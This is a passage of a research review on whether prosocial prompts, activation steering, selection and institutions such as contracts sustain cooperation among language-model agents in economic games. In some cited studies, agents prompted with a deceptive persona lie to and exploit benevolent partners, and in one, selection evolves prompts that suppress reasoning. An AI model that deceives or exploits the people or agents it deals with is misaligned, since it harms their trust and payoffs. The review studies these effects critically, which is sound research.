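The cooperative role had no clear effect in either game. Its public goods result lies within the range of the five runs without a role, and the gain in the bar game is tiny. Even the selfish agents contributed more than the agents in the study's baseline run, which had no role. GPT-3.5 is also a poor model for testing transfer because it hardly followed the incentives, contributing similar amounts even when the pot returned nothing.

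A prompt can also carry over so completely that the model stops responding to the game. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) combined five background stories with four two-player games and ran each combination 300 times per model. The story about two friends made GPT-4 cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and in the other three games. With the other stories, GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and in a game where cooperating is the best selfish choice. It mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and in Snowdrift, a game in which a selfish player should do the opposite of its partner.

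The friendship story therefore changed GPT-4's behaviour mainly in two of the four games. It had little room to increase cooperation in the stag hunt, where GPT-4 already cooperated under the other stories. GPT-4 often justified its choices by the value of a long-term friendship, although the game descriptions gave it no reason to expect one. A model that weighed its friend's payoff would cooperate in many of these games, but so would a model that always picked the friendly option without considering the payoffs.

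### Looking inside the model

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) wrote five short instructions to put others first and gave them unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B in six games. The games included the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and a shared fishery, but no standard coordination game. The altruistic instructions made the model's answers more generous. Instructions to be self-interested changed its answers little, perhaps because the model was already fairly selfish.

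Sun and Zhang then measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between altruistic and self-interested answers. They could make the model more generous without changing the prompt by adding this difference to its activity while it played, a technique called activation steering. The average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100.

The model's language sometimes changed more than its choices. In one game, the model decided how much to pay a player it had harmed. Under the strongest steering, the altruism ratings it received from another model tripled, but its payment rose by only 50 percent. An evaluation based only on the model's explanations would have overestimated the effect on its choices.

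Sun and Zhang also found a separate steering direction for expecting altruism from others. Steering along it changed the model's predictions about another player more than steering along the direction for the model's own altruism did. In this model, concern for others and confidence in them are at least partly separate, as *a* and *p* are in the stag hunt. A prompt that increases concern may therefore leave confidence too low for joint effort. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from single decisions, and the researchers did not test this in a stag hunt.

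In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested whether one steering direction works across games. They found a direction in Llama-3-8B that controlled its choices in the prisoner's dilemma. By varying the model's activity along this direction, they could move its probability of cooperating from almost zero to more than 90 percent.

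In the stag hunt, the same direction strongly pushed the model towards hare. The rank correlation between the strength of the push and the probability of hunting stag was −0.82, where −1 would mean that every stronger push made stag less likely. In Battle of the Sexes, the correlation was between −0.14 and 0.14, and only extreme settings had an effect. Greater concern for the partner should have made stag more attractive, so this direction probably does not represent concern for others in general.

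That conclusion applies to one direction in one small model. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction with new prompts, they got a different direction, which did not control the model's choices in the same way. They also changed the model's activity directly rather than through a prompt, so a written prompt might carry over to another game better or worse.

Their tests of wording suggest another reason a prompt might fail to transfer. Three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer in one word, even though the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff. They still did so when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but no longer did when the researchers replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral ones. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels,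 no model cooperated consistently in any social dilemma.

The same association between words may make an instruction to "be cooperative" more effective. The instruction points to an obvious choice when one option is called "Cooperate", but not when the options are opera and football. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not test prosocial instructions, so this remains a hypothesis. Word association cannot explain the effect of the personas in FAIRGAME's prisoner's dilemma, where the options had neutral labels.

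### Agents facing unfamiliar situations

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams built agents for social situations that were new to the agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the software around the model, which could store memories, do calculations and build prompts.

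The contest presented its games as stories instead of payoff tables. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, and villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In a fifth setting, contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with different details and partners.

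The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a basic "rational" agent. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been fitted too closely to the public scenarios. The hidden scenarios also included some uncooperative partners, whereas the development partners were disposed to cooperate, so some of the drop may come from harder partners rather than unfamiliar situations.

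Agents struggled most when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Good intentions are not enough for such tasks, because an agent that wants all its friends to meet at one pub still has to work out which pub they will accept and convince them to go there. Persuasion also best distinguished the top agents from the rational agent.

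The contest is closer to practical use than a single game with a payoff table, but it provides little evidence about the effect of prompts alone. The teams could change an agent's memory and calculations as well as its instructions, and Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer.

### When the generous players leave

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tried to make agents more cooperative by example and then moved them to a new game. Groups of ten first played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player started with 10 tokens, carried its earnings from round to round, and chose what share of its wealth to contribute each round. The program tripled the pot and divided it equally, which gives an MPCR of 0.3. Some groups included one or two programmed players that always contributed everything.

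The other players ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Hu and colleagues also varied whether players saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether the prompt announced ten rounds or an indefinite game. They ran three groups for each combination, totalling 108 groups and 972 model-driven agents.

Without the generous players, agents typically started by contributing about 55 percent of their wealth, and their contributions then fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. Adding one player programmed to be generous nearly stopped the decline, and adding two made contributions rise by about 1.2 points a round. These figures exclude the programmed players' own contributions. Showing agents what each player contributed helped about as much as adding one generous player.

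The agents also predicted the average contribution of the other players in each round. In groups with two generous players, agents gave about 4 percentage points less, relative to their own predictions, than agents in groups with none. Hu and colleagues interpret this as free-riding on the generous players.

The calculation may overstate free-riding because the average includes the programmed players. Suppose eight agents each contribute 55 percent and two programmed players contribute 100 percent. For each agent, the average contribution of the other nine players is then 65 percent. An agent that predicts this correctly and contributes 55 percent appears to be free-riding by 10 points, although it gives as much as every other agent.

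After the tenth round, each agent played a single-round game with "9 new strangers" and 10 tokens to divide. This game had no programmed players and no record of past contributions. The number of generous players an agent had met earlier had no significant main effect on how much it gave. The choice of model mattered more, with DeepSeek contributing about 4 tokens on average, Gemini giving generously and GPT-4.1 giving very little.

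In one exception, GPT-4.1 agents contributed more in the new game if they had previously played with two generous players and individual contributions had been visible. Only six groups had this combination, and the analysis tested many other combinations, so the result may be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents adapted to their surroundings but did not develop a lasting norm of cooperation. They also report that when generous players were present, the agents' written reasoning contained fewer words about risk (0.80 per 100 characters, down from 0.83) but not more words about cooperation. The drop is too small to add much to the behavioural evidence.

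In the transfer test, Hu and colleagues kept only each agent's final summary of its beliefs, dropping the contribution records that had given agents a reason to cooperate. Without evidence that others were contributing, a conditional cooperator could contribute less even if its attitude had not changed.

The incentives changed as well. In the ten-round game, a group that always contributed everything would triple its wealth every round, turning each player's 10 tokens into 590,490. The new game had no such growth and no future cooperation to protect, so an agent could care about others just as much in both games and still contribute less in the second.

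The generous players also influenced agents by example rather than instruction. A prosocial prompt can stay in place when an agent changes games, whereas an example ends when the player who sets it leaves. The experiment is good evidence that a temporary example may not have a lasting effect, but it does not test whether a standing instruction would transfer. Researchers could test this by giving agents the full record, the summary or nothing in the new game, each with and without a prosocial instruction that applies throughout.

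### An experiment that would test transfer

Very few studies use one prosocial prompt in both a public goods game and a coordination game. The GPT-3.5 study did, but its model barely responded to incentives. FAIRGAME's personas have appeared in both kinds of game, but in separate studies and without a neutral persona for comparison. Bin Tareaf's SILICA tests varied the persona in several games, mainly to measure how sensitive the models were to their prompts.

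A better experiment would place the same few texts before every game. One could tell the agent to maximise the players' total payoff, another could give it one of Phelps and Russell's cooperative roles, and a third could say that the other players are likely to do their part. A neutral text of similar length would be the control. The universalisation prompt from GovSim would not be suitable, because the limit it states applies only to the shared resource in that game. The games should include a public goods game, a stag hunt, a weakest-link game, Battle of the Sexes and a bar game, all with neutral option labels in random order.

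Researchers should also ask agents what they expect the others to do, so that they don't mistake a change in expectations for a change in concern for others. They should score each group by the share of the possible gain it achieves, since no single choice counts as cooperation in all five games.

The weight *a* allows a more precise test. In a four-player public goods game, researchers could vary the MPCR to find where a prompted agent starts to contribute. They could then have the agent play the stag hunt described above, varying how likely they tell it its partner is to hunt stag. If the prompt has given the agent the same concern for others in both games, its two switching points should lie in the same row of this table.

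| Weight on each other player's payoff, *a* | Contributes when the MPCR is above | Hunts stag when the partner's probability of doing so is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 37.5% |

An agent that contributes at every MPCR and hunts stag however unlikely others are to join is probably following a habit of choosing the generous option. If an agent starts contributing at an MPCR of 0.40 but still needs to be 75 percent confident that others will hunt stag before it does, its concern for others has not carried over. An agent may also match the table and still hunt hare with copies of itself because each copy expects the others to hunt hare. It would then need a prompt that changes its expectations, since more altruism would not make hunting stag alone worthwhile.

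## Does a prosocial prompt hold up against free-riders, rival instructions and competition?

A prosocial prompt can keep a model contributing alongside free-riders, but the model then gives up some of its own payoff for a benefit that goes mostly to others. Moral reasons in a prompt also make models more cooperative when the payoffs reward selfishness, though no model in the main study of this effect cooperated consistently. If users copy the agents that earn most, cooperative prompts usually survive in two-player games but are much more likely to disappear in group games.

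### Always contributing or matching the others

In the four-player game with 20 points and an MPCR of 0.4, if three agents follow a prompt to contribute everything and the fourth player free-rides, the three earn 24 points each per round and the free-rider earns 44. The three keep contributing whatever the free-rider does, so the free-rider has no reason to change. A conditional prompt could instead tell each agent to contribute everything in the first round and then match the others' average contribution from the previous round. The table shows what each player would earn over ten rounds if everyone except the free-riders followed the same prompt.

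| Free-riders in the group | Always contribute: each contributor | Always contribute: each free-rider | Match: each matching agent | Match: each free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | – | 320 | – |
| 1 | 240 | 440 | 212 | 271 |
| 2 | 160 | 360 | 194 | 224 |
| 3 | 80 | 280 | 188 | 208 |

Matching protects an agent well when most of the group free-rides, but a single free-rider is enough to start a decline. After the first round, each of the three matching agents sees that the other players contributed an average of 13.3 points, and it contributes the same amount in the next round. The average then drops to 8.9. Contributions keep falling by a third each round, to about half a point in the tenth, and the matching agents end up with less than if they had all kept contributing.

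Matching helps because it changes the fourth player's incentives. With three agents that always contribute, this player earns 440 points by free-riding and 320 by contributing everything. With three matching agents, it earns only 271 by free-riding and still earns 320 by contributing everything. A selfish player who understands the rule therefore has a reason to contribute, at least until the last few rounds, but the matching agents' falling contributions achieve nothing against a player that always free-rides.

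### Cooperative agents among selfish ones

Early language models sometimes contributed less in response to free-riders and sometimes more. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes a network of Claude 2.1 agents playing a public goods game. Agents directly connected to uncooperative ones cut their contributions significantly, and those one step further away cut theirs by less. In another case in the review, agents contributed more to make up for a free-rider.

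A conditional prompt works only if the agent can act on the condition. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told agents with the benevolent persona to care about the other player's payoff as much as their own, but also to "defend your score if they try to exploit it". In the four-player cleaning game, a lone deceptive agent still earned far more than its three benevolent partners. They could have stopped cleaning, but pollution would then have destroyed the apples for everyone. A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones did even worse, earning 0.79 points a round compared with their 3.32 when the agents could exchange messages.

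The benevolent agents coped better with a neutral agent, which pursued its own payoff but did not set out to deceive them. Without messages, a lone neutral agent earned 4.03 points a round, while the three benevolent agents earned 1.72 each. With messages, the neutral agent earned 1.50 and the benevolent agents 2.39. Messages therefore protected the benevolent agents from the neutral agent in this game, although they left them more exposed to a partner that lied.

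*The AI in the Mirror*, by Olivia Long and Carter Teplica, tests prompts more directly in a public goods game. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B, in two-player games of 20 rounds, with 10 points per round and a marginal per-capita return of 0.8. They gave each model a collective, neutral or selfish prompt and ran 100 games for each of the nine prompt combinations.

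In the second of their three studies, GPT-4o with a collective prompt kept its contributions steady or raised them, whatever Claude did. In one version of the game, Qwen3 with a collective prompt kept contributing after a selfish Llama suddenly stopped, whereas Qwen3 with a neutral prompt cut its contributions too.

If one player contributes 10 points and the other nothing, the contributor ends the round with 8 points and the free-rider with 18. Together they have 26, compared with 20 if neither contributes. An agent that keeps contributing is therefore following an instruction to put collective welfare first, even though its partner takes advantage of it. The user it represents ends the round with 2 points fewer than if neither player had contributed.

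### Telling models that they face themselves

Long and Teplica mainly wanted to know whether a partner's identity matters. They told the model that it was playing against "another AI agent" in half of the games and against itself in the other half. The second claim was false in the first two studies.

In the first study, telling the models that they were playing with themselves weakened the effect of both kinds of prompt. When both models had collective prompts, each contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less on average. When both had selfish prompts, each contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more. The increase makes sense for a selfish agent that expects a copy to choose as it does, since both earn 16 points if they contribute everything and 10 if they contribute nothing. The same reasoning cannot explain why collective agents gave less, and the models rarely mentioned their partner's identity when explaining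 their choices.

Most of this effect disappeared in the second study, which reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and no longer repeated the rules and the partner's name every round. The largest average change fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. When both models had selfish prompts, Llama and Qwen3 contributed slightly less if they were told they were playing themselves, whereas in the first study they had contributed more.

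The third study put four real copies of one model in a group, all with the same prompt. With a collective prompt, Claude contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named its partners as copies of itself, and Llama up to 1.5 points more. This is the opposite of the first study's result, but the two studies also differed in wording, group size and whether the claim was true. Telling a model who the other players are can therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of a collective prompt, and these studies are not enough to predict which.

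### Moral reasons against payoffs

A prompt can give a model a moral reason to cooperate and a financial reason not to. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested this conflict with a set of games called MoralSim. Nine models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game, each in a neutral version and three business stories. In one story, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, competing AI companies decide whether to protect users' privacy. In the third, manufacturers decide whether to pay for a less harmful production process.

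In the prisoner's dilemma version of the privacy story, 100 new users are available. The companies get 50 each if both respect privacy. If only one violates privacy, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. The model's opponent was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. Some games also had a survival condition, which ended the game early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold.

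| Model | Cooperation, neutral version, % | Cooperation, moral stories, % | Survival, neutral version, % | Survival, moral stories, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 | 76 | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 68 | 100 | 54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 56 | 100 | 76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20 | 49 | 96 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 20 | 47 | 100 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 30 | 100 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 23 | 97 | 90 |
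| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 15 | 97 | 99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |

The moral stories raised cooperation in every model, but by very different amounts. Backmann and colleagues score higher cooperation as more moral, so GPT-4o-mini ranks first. But half of the opponents always defected, so a sensible conditional cooperator would score only a little over 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to that and matched its opponent's previous move more often than any other model. Its lower score may reflect reciprocity rather than weaker morals.

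How often models followed the moral reason to cooperate depended on both the story and the game. Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models treat a business partner better than a competitor. Every model also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when its survival was at stake. Rewording the prompts changed cooperation by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, although the researchers checked this with just two models and two versions of the game.

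MoralSim's prompts describe profits without telling the model to maximise them, so these results do not show what happens when two instructions conflict. Phelps and Russell's GPT-3.5 experiment comes closer to testing this, because it set altruistic roles against a stated goal of earning money, but its prompts also told the model to follow its role. A clearer test would add an instruction in each MoralSim story to maximise profit, and vary which instruction comes first.

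Cooperating in MoralSim also does not always mean helping the other player. If one company violates privacy in the example above, the two companies still have 100 users between them, and the harm falls mainly on the users. A prompt that asks an agent to consider the other player might therefore have less effect there than one that asks it to consider everyone affected.

### How copying selects prompts

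With the moral stories, GPT-4o stayed above the survival threshold in only 54 percent of the rounds in which it was at risk, while Qwen3, which rarely cooperated, stayed above it in all of them (see table). If users abandon agents that earn too little, they may abandon the most cooperative ones first, even if those agents follow their prompts perfectly.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, simulated this kind of competition. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and had GPT-4o turn the strategies into programs. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each of three prompt formats. The simulation then worked as follows:

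1. It starts with 12 agents, four with each attitude. Before every match, an agent draws one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random.
2. Each agent plays 1,000 rounds against every other agent, and its score is the total it earns.
3. The program picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its score. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, whatever that agent's score.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

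Each agent earned 3 points a round when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. With GPT-4o's basic prompt, aggressive agents earned 1.81 points a round against one another and slightly more than 2 against the rest. Cooperative agents earned 1.55 against aggressive ones but about 3 against everyone else. In the starting population, an aggressive agent therefore averages 2.08 points and a cooperative or neutral one 2.47. As a result, the program copies an aggressive agent 30 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. This small disadvantage adds up over many steps, and aggressive agents took over in only 14 of 100 runs.

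The advantage of cooperating depends on meeting other cooperators. When eight of the 12 agents start out aggressive, the same payoffs give all three attitudes an average of 1.94 points. Selection then favours none of them, and aggressive agents took over in 66 of 100 runs, which matches their initial two-thirds share.

Cooperative strategies did well because they typically cooperated first and then did roughly what their opponent had done. They cooperated in almost every round with one another but in only 37 percent of rounds with aggressive strategies. Neutral strategies behaved in nearly the same way, so the simulation is better evidence that an aggressive prompt is a handicap than that a cooperative prompt is an advantage.

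Willis and colleagues also found that the prompt's format mattered. When GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 2.57 points a round against cooperative ones, up from 2.09. The researchers warn that this makes aggression more viable, but the rewritten strategies earned more because they cooperated more. Aggressive agents that started in the majority also took over less often, in 49 runs instead of 66. From an equal start, they took over in 19 runs instead of 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

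Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the simulation with four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), using 500 runs per setting. With equal starting shares and no errors, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt format, and the neutral attitude in the other two. In four of those 10, however, the cooperative attitude led the neutral one by only one or two percentage points, which is within the sampling error. The result for aggressive agents was clearer, as they took over in only 2 to 27 percent of runs, always less than their initial one-third share.

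Errors made aggression more successful. When the program reversed 10 percent of moves at random and two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive, the aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar writes that two combinations ended above the initial two-thirds share, but the results include a third, at 70 percent. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help aggressive agents because an opponent cannot tell whether a defection was deliberate.

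Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran a similar analysis of their two-player game, which also had random errors, and found that messages can counteract this problem. They resampled the payoffs 2,000 times to allow for chance. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents could resist the other personas in 26 percent of samples. With messages, selection drove deceptive agents out, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70 percent of samples.

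### Agents that pass on their own strategies

In those simulations, the strategies stay fixed and only their popularity changes. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let new agents rewrite the strategies of successful ones, so the prompts could evolve. Twelve copies of a model played a donor game, in which one agent gives some of its resources to another and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors saw how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, along with up to two earlier donations in the same chain.

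After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. The prompt told agents to maximise their own resources, so any generosity arose despite a selfish goal.

Cooperation rose over the generations in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five with GPT-4o, and showed no clear trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose, agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits a game in which generosity benefits an agent only if enough others are generous.

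Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish a recipient by spending their own resources to reduce the recipient's. The option raised Claude's average earnings but sharply lowered Gemini's, because Gemini punished in 14 percent of encounters and Claude in fewer than 0.1 percent.

Selection may not be the main cause of these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make each strategy a little more generous when rewriting it, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility but did not run a comparison with randomly chosen survivors.

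### What a market can change by accident

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), a later market experiment, did include a comparison of this kind. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one that used a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew how the market worked.

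Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged 1 unit for each token, or piece of text, an agent produced. At the initial average of 309 tokens per answer, an agent in the second market lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1, % | Accuracy in round 25, % | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
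|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37 | 94 | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37 | 10 | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38 | 67 | 310 | 383 |

The charge per token shortened answers but also sharply reduced their accuracy, which the market neither rewarded nor penalised. Claude needed to write out its working to get the sums right, and the surviving prompts suppressed this working with lines such as "You are a silent calculator". With random replacement, accuracy tended to rise, though not statistically significantly. The fall in accuracy in the token market therefore came from selection, not from how the model rewrote prompts.

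This experiment involved no social dilemma, so it shows only how a prosocial prompt might disappear without anyone opposing it. If considering other people's interests takes more text than ignoring them, a charge per token would favour agents that ignore them. The charge could also favour cooperation, since GPT-4o contributed far more in Li and Shirado's public goods game when it answered without written reasoning. To predict how a market will affect cooperation, researchers would first have to measure which other traits accompany cooperation in the model concerned.

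### Why groups are a harder test

In the studies where cooperative prompts did well, an agent could refuse to help a selfish partner without hurting anyone else. This was true even in the 12-agent donor game, because each donation goes to a single recipient. In a public goods game, withholding a contribution to punish a selfish player also hurts the other players.

Suppose that a large population contains only free-riders and agents given the matching prompt from the start of this section, that they meet in random pairs for ten rounds, and that users copy whichever type earns more on average. With a multiplier of 1.6, two matching agents earn 320 points each. A matching agent paired with a free-rider earns 196, only 4 points less than a free-rider would earn in its place. The matching prompt therefore spreads if at least 4 percent of agents already use it.

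In groups of four with the same multiplier, at least 59 percent of agents must already use the matching prompt for it to spread. A matching agent does better than a free-rider would in its place only if all three of its partners also match, because one free-rider is enough to start the decline in contributions. A prompt to contribute unconditionally would not spread, because free-riding always earns more when partners don't respond to it.

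The existing group results are consistent with this. In the four-player cleaning game with messages, a lone deceptive agent earned more than 7 points a round, while agents in groups without a deceptive member averaged slightly more than 2. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not simulate selection in that game, but these payoffs suggest that deception would spread when rare. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that newer models made outcomes worse for society in Willis and colleagues' 2026 study of hundreds of agents. It is unclear whether the number of agents or the method of selection explains the contrast with the two-player results.

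The 59 percent threshold applies when agents cannot choose their partners. If matching agents could find one another, or leave a group once a free-rider appeared, they would earn the full 320 points more often, and the same prompt could spread from a smaller share of the population.

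## Do institutions or training sustain cooperation better than prompts?

Institutions can make selfish models cooperate, whereas a prosocial prompt affects only the agents whose users or developers choose to include it. Binding contracts have worked best. Among models told to maximise their own points, contracts raised average payoffs from almost nothing to 80 percent of the gain available from full cooperation. But contracts have to be enforced. Training can make a model cooperate without enforcement or a special prompt, though most of the evidence comes from two-player games. No study has compared all three approaches.

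### Four ways to change the rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played one another in every combination in four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.5, the traveller's dilemma, and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

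The researchers then added one of four mechanisms to each game. With repetition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again and can see the last three rounds. With reputation, partners change every round, but each player can see a new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners, which helps a player tell whether a past defection was exploitation or a response to a known defector.

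A mediator is a program that chooses for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. Suppose it contributes for all three players if they all delegate, and contributes nothing if fewer do. When the other two delegate, a player who also delegates earns 1.5 points, while a player who tries to free-ride earns only 1 because the mediator then contributes nothing for the others. Delegating is also safe, since this mediator contributes for a player only when it contributes for all three.

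A contract attaches payments to actions and takes effect only if every player signs it. In this public goods game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 points. If a contract pays each contributor 1 point, collected equally from the other two players, contributing raises the player's payoff by 0.5 points, whatever the others do. When everyone contributes, the payments cancel out and each player earns 1.5 points.

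The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one and voted on all the proposals, and the group then played with the one that won. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four dilemmas | Prisoner's dilemma | Three-player public goods | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
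| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked as well with three players as with two, but every other mechanism lost much of its effect in the three-player public goods game. With repetition, the models cooperated less than half as much in that game as in the two-player one, even though the chance of another round was 80 percent. In both games, a chance of at least 50 percent is enough for the threat of ending cooperation to deter a selfish player. As in *The Memory Curse*, part of the reason for the drop may be that cooperation has a lower payoff in the public goods game. A group of three is also more likely than a pair to include a model that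 cooperates poorly.

### Why the results differ when the theory does not

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that produces it. With repetition or reputation, the players agree to cooperate and go back to defecting if anyone breaks the agreement. This requires a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller record. With a mediator or contract, the players defect unless the group adopts the right proposal.

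The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it doesn't guarantee that players will reach it. If everyone expects everyone else to defect and to reject any contract, defecting is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Repetition therefore turns a social dilemma into something like a stag hunt. In the repeated public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before they had seen any other player defect.

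A well-designed contract removes this uncertainty once everyone has signed, because each player then earns more by contributing, whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts had this property. One good proposal was often enough, since all the players could vote for it. Mediators failed more often because GPT-4o and Qwen did not consistently delegate to them, even to the mediator that won the vote.

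Reputation was the least effective at sustaining cooperation, and more information made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They seem to have had trouble using the records, which fits the finding in *The Memory Curse* that longer histories can reduce cooperation.

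Payoffs can also be unequal even when the average is high. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repeats, and each combination of models ran only three times. Tewolde's team describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

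### What selection did to the models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to the models that earned most. The simulation began with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this switching removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, had earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, so its share shrank.

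With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection instead raised cooperation almost to the maximum, even in the repeated public goods game, where the score rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Poor cooperators earned less because other models stopped cooperating with them. As their share fell, the remaining models cooperated more often. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because scores under reputation depend on a changing mix of partners.

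These results are encouraging for institutions, but the simulation selected from only six general-purpose models. None was built to exploit a particular mechanism, as a determined user's agent might be.

### The stag hunt reverses the ranking

In the stag hunt, which the researchers ran as a separate check, contracts were the least effective mechanism. The best outcome gives each player 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two kinds of reputation. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt stag. Contracts raised GPT-5.2's average from 3.42 to 4.69, but GPT-4o's rose only from 3.25 to 3.53 and Qwen's stayed at about 3.5.

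Players in a stag hunt need confidence in one another more than payments. A contract can supply that confidence by making stag the better choice for each player, but it also gives them more to work out. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. Like a prompt, an institution that solves a public goods game can therefore be a poor choice for a coordination game.

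### Should developers rely on prompts?

Tewolde and colleagues argue that prosocial prompts depend on well-meaning users or developers. A user who wants an agent to free-ride can leave the prompt out. They also argue that incentives may override the prompts, because optimising agents for success in one-off dilemmas tends to produce defection. They make the same case against moral training, which depends on the companies that provide the models.

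Their experiment supports the second argument only indirectly. Selection worked against a cooperative model, but every agent had a selfish goal, so the experiment did not test a prosocial prompt. A prompt such as "match what the others contribute" might have made repetition more effective in the public goods game. Testing each mechanism with and without such a prompt would show whether institutions replace prosocial prompts or work better alongside them.

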